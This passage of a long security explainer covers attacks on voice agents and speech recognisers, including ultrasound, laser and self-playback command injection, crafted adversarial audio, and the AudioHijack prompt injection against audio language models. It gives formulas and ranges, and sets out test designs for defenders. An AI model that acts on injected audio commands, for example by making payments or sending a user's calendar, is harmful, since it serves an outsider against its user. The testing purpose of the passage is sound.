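Amazon called this string of events unlikely, which is true of any one conversation. But each question narrowed the answers the recogniser favoured, first to a list of names and then to yes or no. A bias that strong can override the sound, as with "fifty" and "fifteen". The number of devices matters too. As an invented example, suppose that ten million speakers each wake by mistake once a week, and that each of the three later errors follows the one before it 1% of the time. One false wake in a million then completes the chain, so ten recordings are wrongly sent each week.

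Two spoken checks could have caught the Echo's mistake, but both failed because the answers came through the same microphone and recogniser as the original error. One of the owners said she had heard no questions. In this case a real product accepted an approval that nobody had given, whereas the earlier worry that an agent could mistake the hum of a fridge for "okay" was an inference.

Established news outlets seem not to have reported a comparable accident from 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that such accidents have stopped. The Portland family found out only because the recipient was someone who knew them and phoned. A mistaken request to a calendar or payment service would not have led to a phone call.

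### When the agent commands itself

Most of these routes need a second device to make the sound. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) removed that requirement by making an Echo play commands to itself. The Echo's microphone picked up speech from its own loudspeaker, and Alexa carried out the commands as if a person in the room had spoken them.

An attacker could get the audio onto the speaker in two ways. One was to publish a voice app that plays a radio station and persuade people to open it. The station's operator could then send commands to many speakers at once and change the commands at any time. The other was to connect a phone to the Echo by Bluetooth. This required about 25 seconds near the device but no PIN, and afterwards the phone could reconnect whenever it was in range, even days later.

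Both routes depended on the Echo continuing to play after it detected its wake word, but it also lowered the volume at that point, which could spoil the rest of the command. The team found a bug that kept the volume up during Bluetooth playback and doubled the recognition rate on average. With this bug and a second one, the Echo carried out 99% of the self-issued commands correctly. The commands included controlling lights and door locks, buying items and changing calendars. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity.

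The commands were ordinary synthetic speech that anyone in the room could hear. In trials in three volunteers' homes, the attack still went undetected and kept working in most cases. Three homes are too few to estimate a rate, but the result counts against the assumption that somebody will always notice. The team also tried crafted audio that disguises a command, but its success rate was too low to rely on.

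If a current agent reads incoming messages aloud, a stranger may be able to attack it without a malicious radio station, by sending an email that contains the wake word and a request. *Alexa versus Alexa* does not test this. A tester can easily try it with the device in the open, against a wall and among other objects, because nearby surfaces change how much of its own sound reflects back to the microphone.

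### Commands in ultrasound

People can't hear sounds above about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), and a low-pass filter in a device's audio circuit should remove them. Ultrasound injection works because the microphone and its amplifier distort the signal before it reaches the filter.

The attacker starts with recorded speech, m(t), and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier. With a carrier frequency f_c, the transmitted sound is

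s_in(t) = [1 + m(t)] cos(2πf_c t)

If f_c is 25 kHz and m(t) is a 2 kHz tone, this sound contains only 23, 25 and 27 kHz, so a person in the room hears nothing. A perfectly linear microphone would multiply it by a constant, and the filter would then remove it all. A real one adds a small squared term:

s_out(t) = A s_in(t) + B s_in(t)²

Since cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, the squared term splits into two parts:

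B s_in² = (B/2)[1 + m(t)]² + (B/2)[1 + m(t)]² cos(4πf_c t)

The second part lies around 50 kHz, and the filter removes it along with the A term. The first part no longer contains the carrier. It expands to

B/2 + B m(t) + (B/2) m(t)²

The constant B/2 makes no sound. B m(t) is the attacker's speech at its normal frequencies, now inside the device as an electrical signal. Every later stage, including the recogniser, receives it as speech.

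The last term is distortion, which can make the attack fail. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent a 400-hertz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet this way and found unwanted overtones at 800 and 1,200 hertz. (The squared term explains the 800-hertz overtone, but the 1,200-hertz one needs higher powers that the formula leaves out.) With carriers below 23 kHz, the overtones were stronger than the tone, and recognisers rejected speech sent on those carriers. Each device therefore has its own range of usable carriers.

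The range is short partly because the hidden command comes from the squared term, which falls to a quarter when the ultrasound reaches the microphone at half the pressure. Doubling the distance therefore weakens a hidden command by about 12 decibels, compared with 6 for a human voice. Air also absorbs ultrasound. More power helps only up to a point because loudspeakers distort too, so a strong transmitter starts to produce the command audibly.

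Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices with a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. Some of the maximum distances were:

| Device | Command, once awake | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not applicable |
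| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

Four of these devices ran Siri, so the differences come largely from the microphones and circuits. Two phones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker can buy the same model as the target and practise on it. Noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time against office noise but only 30% of the time against street noise. A portable transmitter, made from a phone and less than three dollars' worth of parts, worked from up to 27 cm away.

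Other experiments have extended the range of these attacks. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reports 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an array of 61 ultrasonic loudspeakers that reached 7.6 metres. The array split the command between the loudspeakers so that each leaked little audible sound.

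### The same trick through ordinary loudspeakers

To bring an ultrasonic loudspeaker within two metres, an attacker must get into the room or walk past the victim. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, instead used loudspeakers that the victim already owns. A phone, television or laptop can usually play frequencies up to about 22 kHz, and most adults hear little above 16 kHz. An attacker can therefore place a command between 16 and 22 kHz and hide it in a video, a website or an app.

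A recogniser needs a band about 6 kHz wide to transcribe a command. The modulation described above produces two mirror-image copies of the command, one on each side of the carrier. Together they take up 12 kHz, twice what is available, so part of the signal would be audible. Xia and colleagues transmitted only one of the copies, and the microphone's distortion still recovered the speech.

In the NUIT-1 version of the attack, a device's loudspeaker plays the malicious command to the device's own microphone. The device mutes or lowers its loudspeaker soon after it detects the wake word, so the rest of the command has to fit into 0.77 seconds. In NUIT-2, the loudspeaker and microphone belong to different devices, and this time limit does not apply. The team's project page lists demonstrations in which commands were sent to an Echo through a television and to phones through a car's audio system,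 and in which sound from a Zoom meeting triggered an assistant. A remote participant can therefore reach a device that is not part of the call.

Xia and colleagues list further limits in their presentation slides. Some young children can hear the signal. Phone loudspeakers are weak and give NUIT-2 only a short range. Those in televisions, laptops and cars reach farther, though the slides give no distances. The attacker may also need a sample of the user's voice to pass a voice check. An attacker could silence the assistant's spoken reply only on Siri, so a person near any other device would still hear the reply.

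### Commands carried by light

Sugawara and colleagues varied a laser's brightness to match a recorded command and aimed it at the opening of a microphone. The microphone turned the changes in light into an electrical signal, as it does with sound. A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, so it does not fade as sound does.

To find out why microphones respond to light, researchers opened one and lit its parts separately. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip that processes the microphone's output, because light generates a current there. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this effect. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane move.

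The researchers tested 17 devices and counted a distance as a success only if the device recognised all the test commands three times in a row. With a laser at 5 milliwatts, the American legal limit for pointers, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. A 60-milliwatt laser worked on every device, from at least 50 metres for most smart speakers but only 5 metres for two Android phones. In a more realistic trial, they commanded a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window and in windy conditions.

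The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone, a telephoto lens and a steady mount. A thick fabric cover may block the laser beam, and a phone in somebody's hand is hard to hit. The owner might also notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lamps or its spoken reply. The attacker's first command can turn down the volume of the reply, and an infrared beam leaves no visible spot, though for safety the team tried one only at 30 cm. A modified laser torch lit the whole device at once and needed no precise aim, but the team tested it at only 10 metres.

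### Remedies, and who has adopted them

The most direct defense against ultrasonic commands is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example, but in their table the newer iPhone 7 Plus accepted ultrasonic commands at 18 cm. A tester therefore can't assume that a new model is resistant because an earlier one was. The researchers also propose a circuit that detects a modulated carrier before the filter, recovers the hidden speech and subtracts it from the signal.

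This check has to happen before the audio is filtered and downsampled. The filter removes a carrier above 20 kHz, and conversion to 16,000 samples a second removes everything above 8 kHz, including the band that NUIT uses. A developer who receives only the final audio can't look for the carrier, so the protection has to come from the device's manufacturer. Xia and colleagues' proposed defence has the same requirement, since it checks whether the audible speech was produced by a signal above 16 kHz.

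Attacks leave some traces in the audible band. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that attack recordings differed from the others between 500 and 1,000 hertz, and they trained a small classifier on features of the recordings. It sorted all 14 test clips correctly, but only seven of them were attacks, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 65%. All the clips were synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri".

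A manufacturer can block lasers by putting an opaque barrier in front of the microphone's membrane, with room for sound to travel around it. Software can instead compare the signals from a device's microphones, since sound reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one. None of the devices in *Light Commands* required these signals to match, and the torch's wide beam could defeat a device that did. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes detecting artefacts that the laser leaves in the signal.

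Self-issued commands are easier to stop. Esposito and colleagues' attack fails if the device stops playing audio as soon as it detects its wake word, because the rest of the command is never played. A device could also compare the incoming request with its copy of the audio it was playing.

Little public evidence shows that manufacturers have adopted these measures. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and a large microphone supplier before they published. They had seen several microphone makers cover the chip with opaque resin, but this was uncommon in smart speakers. Resin also protects only the chip. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems, that most defences address one type of attack, so a device with a light barrier may still accept ultrasound. Without a manufacturer's test results for the exact model, a tester should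 assume these routes are open.

### Are these attacks too difficult to matter?

The ultrasound experiments mostly worked within two or three metres, and lasers need a clear view and careful aim. For most households, it seems a burglar would have easier ways to open a door. No well-documented crime appears to have used either method. The devices in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues note that physical attacks depend heavily on the device and the conditions of delivery.

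The objection is weaker for attacks that use the victim's own loudspeaker. Someone who hides a command in a popular video needs no special equipment and doesn't have to be near the victim. In one scenario in Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri*, the victim is only browsing a website. The rarity of attacks also doesn't protect an organisation that someone has singled out. If a smart speaker can unlock an office and is visible from the street, an attacker has good reason to set up a laser on a tripod and aim it at the speaker.

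A better language model won't remove the weakness either, because the hidden speech enters at the microphone. It could even make matters worse, since a recogniser that works well in noise may also correctly transcribe a distorted ultrasonic command. This is a guess that would need testing with current agents on current hardware.

Which sounds to test first depends on where the agent runs. For an agent that answers phone calls, the tester should start with voicemails and other voices on the line. Such an agent has no microphone of its own for a laser to hit, and the phone network removes ultrasound, although an attacker could still inject a command at the caller's handset. For a speaker in a living room, the tester should start with television, bystanders and the device's own playback, which need no special equipment. Ultrasound and laser tests can wait until those results are in, unless the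 agent controls a door, a vehicle or a large payment.

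## Testing a speech recogniser against crafted audio

Crafted audio exploits the recogniser, whereas ultrasound and lasers carry ordinary speech into a microphone without anyone hearing it. A tester needs to separate the results for garbling, which only makes the transcript wrong, from those for a targeted attack, which plants a command such as "pay Ann Lee five hundred dollars". Garbling is much easier, so a high success rate for it is weak evidence that anyone could plant a command.

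### How the search works

Let x be the original recording, d the perturbation and t the text that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the quietest d that makes the recogniser transcribe x + d as t. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, expressed this as a single quantity to minimise:

‖d‖² + c × L(x + d, t)

L(x + d, t) = −log P(t | x + d)

The first term adds up the squared changes to all the samples, so it grows with the loudness of the perturbation. L is the transcription loss, which is close to 0 when the recogniser gives t a probability near 1 and large when that probability is near 0. The weight c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is small, the search produces a sound too faint to change the transcript. If c is large, the search adds more noise to make the recogniser transcribe the command. Carlini and Wagner also capped the loudness of d and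 lowered the cap after each success, until the search found no solution.

A two-second clip has 32,000 samples. The gradient of the loss has one number for each sample, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that sample rose slightly. The attacker moves every sample a little in the direction that lowers the loss, calculates the gradient for the new sound, and repeats. Developers train recognisers with the same calculation, but they use it to adjust the weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

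A change too small for a person to care about can still alter a recogniser's output because thousands of tiny effects add up. As an invented example, suppose that changing one sample by one unit, on a scale that runs to 32,768, shifts the log-odds of the target sentence by only 0.0001. Changing all 32,000 samples by ten units, each in the helpful direction, shifts the log-odds by 32, enough to make an almost impossible sentence almost certain. Random hiss of the same size pushes about half of the samples the wrong way, so its effects mostly cancel and the log-odds typically shift by about 0.18. A good score on noisy recordings is therefore not evidence that a recogniser resists crafted ones.

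In real recognisers, effects don't add up this neatly. Carlini and Wagner found that one large step along the first gradient could garble a transcript but did not produce a chosen phrase. That took many small steps, with the gradient recalculated after each one.

### From strange noises to exact sentences

Early attacks built new sounds instead of altering existing recordings. The best known appeared in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). Its sounds were mostly unintelligible to people but could still make an attentive listener suspicious, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018). The version that didn't need access to the target's weights took about 32 hours to prepare and had a range of about half a metre, according to *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah,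 Warren and colleagues, 2020). This survey is also the main source of doubts about this whole line of research.

Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could start from almost any recording. They took 100 clips of speech, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and attacked DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla. All 1,000 attempts produced the chosen phrase with every letter correct. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels (dB) below the peak of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. This compares peaks, so it isn't quite the same as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 31 dB. 95% of the perturbations were between 15 and 45 dB below the speech. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics processor of the time.

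Some goals needed a louder perturbation than others:

| Attacker's goal | Peak of the perturbation relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing | below −45 dB |
| Replace speech with a chosen phrase | −31 dB |
| Make classical music transcribe as a chosen phrase | −20 dB |
| Pack in 50 characters per second, DeepSpeech's maximum | −18 dB |

Making a recogniser transcribe nothing was the easiest attack. An attacker can therefore use a much quieter sound to make an agent miss "cancel that payment" than to get it to make a new payment.

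These perturbations were also fragile. Carlini and Wagner could stop one from working by adding random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech. A version that survived such noise had to be about 10 dB louder, and one that survived MP3 compression about 15 dB louder. None worked when played through a loudspeaker. A refined method lowered the average level to −38 dB, but only for a decoder that takes the most probable character at each step. With beam search, the output was often close to the target but not identical. A test can therefore give the wrong answer if the recogniser's decoder settings differ from the product's.

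### Through a loudspeaker, inside a song

*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used commands hidden in music to attack Kaldi, an open toolkit whose recognisers combined a neural network with older statistical methods. The team put 12 commands into 26 songs, which gave more than 200 altered songs, and all of them worked when fed to the recogniser as files. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB, so the perturbation had at most about 4% of the song's power.

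To make the songs work when played through a loudspeaker, the team added random noise during the search, so that only perturbations that tolerated some interference succeeded. They then played two of the commands in a meeting room, recorded them with an iPhone 1.5 metres away, and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60 to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker. However, the perturbations were much louder. The SNR fell to 1.3 dB for one command and 1.7 dB for the other, which means the perturbation had roughly 70% of the song's power.

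The team asked 204 people to listen. Between 15% (soft music) and 28% (rock) of listeners noticed something abnormal in the files. For the loudspeaker versions, 65% did, though most of those who could name a source blamed the loudspeaker or a radio. Nobody in either group could make out a word of the command. A command described as "hidden" may therefore be audible but unintelligible. That may be enough to avoid suspicion in a shop or café, where people expect poor sound.

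### Shaping the change to fit human hearing

A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect known as masking. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder discards detail that masking would hide. Two teams used masking to hide the perturbation, placing it where the original sound would make it inaudible.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the loudness term with a penalty for audible excess. For each short stretch of sound it is

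average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, in decibels, and θ(k) is the level below which the original recording masks it. The penalty is zero while the perturbation stays under θ, even if it contains a lot of energy.

Schönherr and colleagues applied this idea to Kaldi and found that the hearing limit made the attack much less accurate. They measured the word error rate (WER) against the attacker's text, so a low rate means a successful attack. The WER was about 2% with no hearing limit, 36% when the perturbation could exceed the masking threshold by up to 20 dB, and 138% when it could not exceed the threshold at all, which means that most commands failed. The headline success rate of up to 98% therefore doesn't apply to perturbations that stay strictly below the threshold. Music hid commands better than speech did. The attack worked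 best at up to about four speech sounds per second, so "pay Ann Lee five hundred dollars", which has 21, would need about five seconds of audio.

In a listening test, people understood the original words as well as in the unaltered audio, and they never understood the hidden ones. The attack used the Kaldi recogniser's weights and fed audio files directly to it, without playing them through a speaker.

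Qin and colleagues attacked Google's Lingvo recogniser and got it to output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. They also ran listening tests with 80 people recruited online. When asked, listeners reported noise in 19% of unaltered clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard an original and its masked version side by side, they picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The change was therefore very hard to notice without the original for comparison, which a victim would never have.

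The team then simulated the echoes of 100 rooms, and both kinds of attack failed every time. They next minimised the average loss over many simulated rooms to make the perturbation work across them. This restored much of the attacks' success but made the perturbation audible again.

| Attack | Exact sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Same listeners, unaltered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
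| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Masked | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Built for rooms | 63% | 100% | 6% |
| Built for rooms, then masked | 50% | 83% | 6% |

No row combines a high success rate in rooms with a sound that people don't notice. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks did not work fully over the air, and they say this must be solved before anyone could demonstrate a practical security concern.

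### The case for doubt

By 2020 many papers had reported attacks with success rates near 100%, but Abdullah and colleagues argued that most of these attacks could not be used against real products. Most of the targeted attacks in their survey needed the target's weights, which companies such as Amazon and Apple keep secret. Without the weights, an attacker must build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target.

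One research team tested whether clips crafted to fool one copy of a speech recogniser would transfer to another, under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights. Using Carlini and Wagner's method, they made 17,243 clips that one copy transcribed as one of 11 target sentences, such as "open the door". None of the clips worked on another copy, and the target sentence never appeared among the other copy's ten most probable transcripts. Transfer was no easier between copies trained with the same seed, which the team attributes to small unpredictable variations in how graphics processors carry out training. A second method, designed to make the recogniser more confident in the wrong sentence, produced 239,968 clips, and none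 of those transferred either.

The survey found equally serious limits on attacks played through loudspeakers. The few that sounded like normal audio and worked over the air needed the target model's weights and often hours of preparation, had a range of a metre or two at most, and were sensitive to background noise. Only one attack in the survey worked over a telephone network, and it could garble a transcript but not choose one. In 2020 this was good news for agents that answer phone calls, but it may no longer hold.

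Abdullah and colleagues also criticise the evidence that people can't hear the attacks. Many papers reported only the size of the perturbation, but the ear is more sensitive to some sounds than others, so a numerically small change can be jarring. When researchers did ask listeners, they seldom considered age, first language, hearing range, playback equipment or background noise. Carlini and Wagner, for example, called their perturbations nearly inaudible on the basis of decibels and invited readers to listen for themselves. Qin and colleagues later tested such clips, and listeners heard noise in two thirds of them.

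This is a strong argument, but the transfer experiment also gave a more worrying result when the team repeated it with an easier target, the sentence that the recogniser already considered second most likely. With this target, 6.5% of the quieter clips and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For the third most likely sentence, the rates were 3% and 31%. Abdullah and colleagues treat these figures as proof that transfer is hard even in the easiest case. For a payment agent, the easiest case may be the dangerous one, because the second most likely transcript of "pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars" could well be "pay Ann Lee fifty dollars". The models shared their design and training data, so the rates between unrelated products would probably be lower. A tester should still include such near misses among the targets, and most published attacks leave them out.

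### Replies from attacks on real services

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, attacked services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek without knowing their weights and without first crafting the audio on a substitute model. Their program sent a crafted clip to the service and used the returned transcript to choose the next attempt. It needed only the final text, whereas earlier attacks of this kind had relied on confidence scores, which a provider can stop returning. A clip contains nearly 100,000 values, too many to vary at once, so the program divided them into smaller groups and improved each group separately.

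The attack succeeded every time, with an average SNR of 14.4 dB, after about 30,000 queries per clip. For a five-second clip, that is about 42 hours of audio. At a hypothetical price of two cents a minute, the queries would cost $50, so an attacker who stole more than that would recover the cost. But a provider could notice an account that submits tens of thousands of nearly identical recordings, and the attacker still has to deliver the finished clip to the victim as a file.

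Zheng and colleagues used a separate method for loudspeakers that needed no queries. It used gradients to find the parts of a spoken command that matter most to recognition, then blended them into another recording. The resulting audio worked over the air against Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon's Echo and iFlytek, with an average success rate of 52%. The average SNR was 9.7 dB, and volunteers who heard a clip once recognised 6.4% of the commands.

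These results refute the strongest sceptical claim, that crafted audio can't transfer to a commercial product, but they are consistent with Abdullah and colleagues' experiment. That experiment tested perturbations fitted closely to one model's quirks, which other models don't share. Zheng and colleagues' clips probably transferred because they contained disguised traces of the real command, which any good recogniser might detect. If so, an attacker who wants a clip to transfer must put more of the command into the sound, and a few more people will hear it.

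The sceptical argument never applied to every attack. Abdullah and colleagues say that signal-processing attacks, which exploit the way recognisers compress sound before identifying words, do transfer between recognisers. Members of the same team had developed two such attacks. One produced noisy commands that worked on 12 systems, from about 30 centimetres away when played aloud. The other, the garbling attack that worked over the telephone, needed about 15 queries and no knowledge of the target.

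Attacks may not need to transfer between models to work on many current agents, because a developer who builds a cascade on an open recogniser is using weights that attackers can also obtain. Training that recogniser further on the company's own recordings may not help much. *CommanderSong* found that two of three commands made for Kaldi worked fully on products from iFlytek, while none worked on DeepSpeech, and Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek's recogniser was a retrained version of a Kaldi model. An attacker can also target several known models at once. *CommanderSong* modified ten of its altered songs further until DeepSpeech also transcribed the commands, and found that Kaldi still transcribed them, at least when it received the songs as files.

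### Newer recognisers and sounds that work on any recording

The experiments so far used recognisers that few new agents contain. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models that process sound, video and text together in *SoundBreak*. Changing only the sound caused failures in up to 96% of cases, and the altered audio still had some effect after the team simulated room echoes. The attacks were designed to cause errors, not to produce a particular output. As in the earlier experiments, audio crafted against one model had limited effect on others.

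*SoundBreak* describes some of these attacks as having low distortion, but its limit was an SNR of 0 dB (on a variant of the measure that ignores overall volume). At 0 dB the perturbation can be as powerful as the original sound, and most listeners would notice it. The effect on Whisper depended mainly on how loud the perturbation was, and the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time only under severe distortion. This is weak evidence that faint sounds are less likely to garble Whisper's transcripts. The results don't show how easily an attacker could use Whisper's own weights to craft audio that it transcribes as a chosen command.

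A perturbation made for one recording is useless against live speech, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what the user will say. A universal perturbation avoids this problem. The attacker minimises the average loss over a large collection of recordings,

average over x of L(x + d, t)

and obtains one d that also works on speech outside the collection. It has to overcome many different sentences, so it usually needs to be louder. The attacker can play it over the user's voice, or as a short segment just before the user speaks.

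A crafted segment can also target the special tokens that Whisper's decoder uses to mark the end of a transcript and to choose between transcribing and translating. A segment that the model takes for the end marker stops it from transcribing, and one that selects translation makes it translate the speech instead. Neither attack has to produce a chosen sentence, and Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that an empty transcript is the easiest target. An agent that receives no transcript makes no wrong payment, but it may also miss a "no" when it asks for approval. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone testing a cascade built on it can search for these segments directly.

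In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) use universal perturbations to alter a caller's voice during a call so that the other person understands it but an eavesdropper's recogniser does not. To keep the voice pleasant, their program, AudioShield, adds a fixed perturbation to a compressed code of the speech rather than to the sound itself. An encoder produces the code, and a decoder turns the altered code back into speech. The team trained the perturbation on its own recogniser and used it against others.

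AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time on each of seven recognisers, including services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba and two systems built on large language models. Its average success rate over the air was 69%. On Google's service it beat the best earlier method by 28 percentage points. This is the best evidence here that garbling transfers to modern recognisers without any queries. The team used a chosen sentence to train the perturbation, but counted any garbled transcript from the other recognisers as a success, whether or not it matched that sentence. In one illustration, "Hi, I am Alice" is transcribed as "The bottom of the wall".

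A bank's voice agent will probably mishear a customer who uses the tool for privacy, and it can't distinguish that customer from a malicious caller.

Garbling can also be hard for people to notice. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) tested five recognisers and human listeners on the same altered clips. At the mildest setting, the human WER rose only from 7 to 10%, while DeepSpeech's rose from 13 to 35%. At the next setting, the human WER was 28%. Testing people and machines on the same audio is good practice because it shows how much of the damage is specific to the machine.

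### Setting up a test

If the agent uses an open recogniser, the tester should use its weights to craft the audio, since an attacker would. Results from audio crafted on a substitute model are weaker evidence, and a failure to transfer shows only that one method failed. Abdullah and colleagues' 239,968 failures would put a very low upper limit on that method's success rate against those models, but Zheng and colleagues succeeded with a different method.

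Three kinds of target transcript are worth including: one that changes a single argument, such as "fifteen" to "fifty"; a complete command unrelated to the original words; and silence. The tester then sends each clip through the channels the product uses. An agent that opens voicemails gets the file after the phone network and voicemail system have compressed it, while for a kitchen speaker the tester plays the clip through a loudspeaker at several distances.

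Every clip also needs two controls. The first is the original recording with random noise added at the same SNR. If the noise causes as many errors as the perturbation, the attack is no more effective than noise. The second is the original recording with the spoken command mixed in at the level of the perturbation. If the recogniser transcribes that command just as well, an attacker could play quiet speech instead of searching for a perturbation.

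The tester records both the transcript and the tool call. Carlini and Wagner counted a single wrong letter as a failure, but a language model that receives "pay an lee five hundred dollar" will probably still make the payment. An attack can also fail despite a perfect transcript if the agent asks a question or refuses. The most important measure is the share of clips after which the agent makes the tool call the attacker intended, with the intended arguments.

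### How to read a claimed success rate

Four facts about an experiment determine what its success rate means for a particular agent:

- **Target:** whether the attacker had the weights, could send queries, or had no access at all. With queries, the number needed also matters.
- **Channel:** whether the sound reached the recogniser as a file, through simulated echoes, or from a real loudspeaker, and at what distance.
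- **Result:** whether success meant the exact command, a share of its words, or any error.
- **Listeners:** whether people heard the clips and what the researchers asked them, or whether the only evidence is an SNR.

Experiments in the same paper can produce different results, so figures reported together need to come from the same experiment. Zheng and colleagues' 100% success rate required 30,000 queries and audio supplied as a file, while their 52% rate, over the air on commercial devices, required neither. "Works on commercial devices over the air with 100% success" would combine the two results into a claim they never made.

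Applied to the highest loudspeaker result in *CommanderSong* and the main result in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, the list gives this:

| | *CommanderSong*, 96% | Jin and colleagues, over 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Weights known | No access |
| Channel | Loudspeaker, 1.5 metres from a phone that recorded for Kaldi | File; 69% over the air |
| Result | Share of the command's words | Garbling |
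| Listeners | 65% noticed something abnormal, none understood the command | Listeners judged the sound quality better than that of earlier methods |

The third row changes the meaning of both numbers. The 96% is for a 12-word command, "Okay google" followed by "call" and nine digits. If 4% of the words were wrong, each playing had about half a wrong word on average, and one wrong digit is enough to call a different number. The complete command could have come through in as few as 52% of playings, if the errors were spread as evenly as possible, or as many as 96%, if they all fell in the same few playings. The same command scored 60% from a laptop's loudspeaker, so the complete command may never have come through that way.

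Jin and colleagues' 75% figure is more relevant to a current product, because the recognisers are newer and the attacker knew nothing about them. It suggests that someone who can alter a caller's audio could make most requests fail or come out wrong. It doesn't measure how often a payment would go to someone the attacker chose.

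## Testing models that act on audio directly

When crafted audio misdirects a cascade, the log contains a false transcript. If a user asks an audio language model to summarise a voicemail and it sends an email instead, the log may contain only the recording, the request and the tool call, with no transcript.

A separate recogniser would probably transcribe only the caller's ordinary words, because crafted audio that works on one model often doesn't work on another. Asking the audio language model what the recording contains isn't a reliable check either, because that is a new request and the recording may affect the answer differently.

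Spoken commands and the recordings a model is asked to analyse also reach the language model as the same kind of tokens or vectors. If the model is summarising a voicemail that includes the sentence "email me the calendar", it should mention the request without obeying it, but nothing in the sound itself marks the sentence as part of the recording to be summarised rather than a command.

### Attacks by outsiders and attacks by users

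A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its safety rules, for instance by putting a forbidden question in a story. The user controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. In auditory prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who controls only the recording, doesn't know what the user will ask, and must avoid alerting the user. Chen and colleagues compared nine earlier attacks on audio language models, and eight required control over the user's spoken or written instructions.

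A good result on a jailbreak test is weak evidence that a model resists injection, because jailbreak tests count harmful answers and an injected action can look harmless. Sending an email, for example, breaks no content rule and does damage only because the user didn't ask for it. A model that refuses every dangerous question could still follow an injected instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger.

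The ninth attack was the first demonstration of auditory prompt injection. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered a sound to make the model include an instruction in its own answer. The answer became part of the conversation, so the instruction could steer later replies. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as a proof of concept on two models and say that people could hear the change to the sound.

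### How AudioHijack works

Chen and colleagues' own method, AudioHijack, dates from April 2026, and the team presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It also targets the model's answer, by searching for a sound that makes the model begin with words the attacker has chosen, such as a sentence agreeing to download a file. Since each word depends partly on those before it, the model tends to continue from the planted opening and make the tool call. Mixing a spoken command into the recording would be simpler, but the user might notice it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions.

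Let x be the altered recording, c the user's request and r the planted answer. The attacker minimises

−log P(r | x, c)

This loss adapts the one Carlini and Wagner used against speech recognisers. It replaces the transcript with an answer and adds the user's request as a condition. Three obstacles make it harder to minimise than the original.

The search depends on knowing how a slight change in the sound would change the answer. Models that use discrete tokens break this calculation, because a slight change usually leaves the same codebook entry nearest and so seems to have no effect at all. For the purpose of calculating the gradient, AudioHijack replaces the choice of a single entry with a mixture in which nearer entries count for more. Leaving out some random noise that the method adds, the weight of entry k is

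exp(−d_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ)

where d_k is the distance from the vector to the entry and τ sets how evenly the weights spread. With two entries at distances 1 and 2, and τ = 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. Moving the sound slightly towards the second entry now shifts the weights slightly, which shows the attacker which direction helps. The model itself still receives a single entry each time.

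The user's request is the next obstacle, because the attacker can't see it. AudioHijack minimises the average loss over a collection of sample requests:

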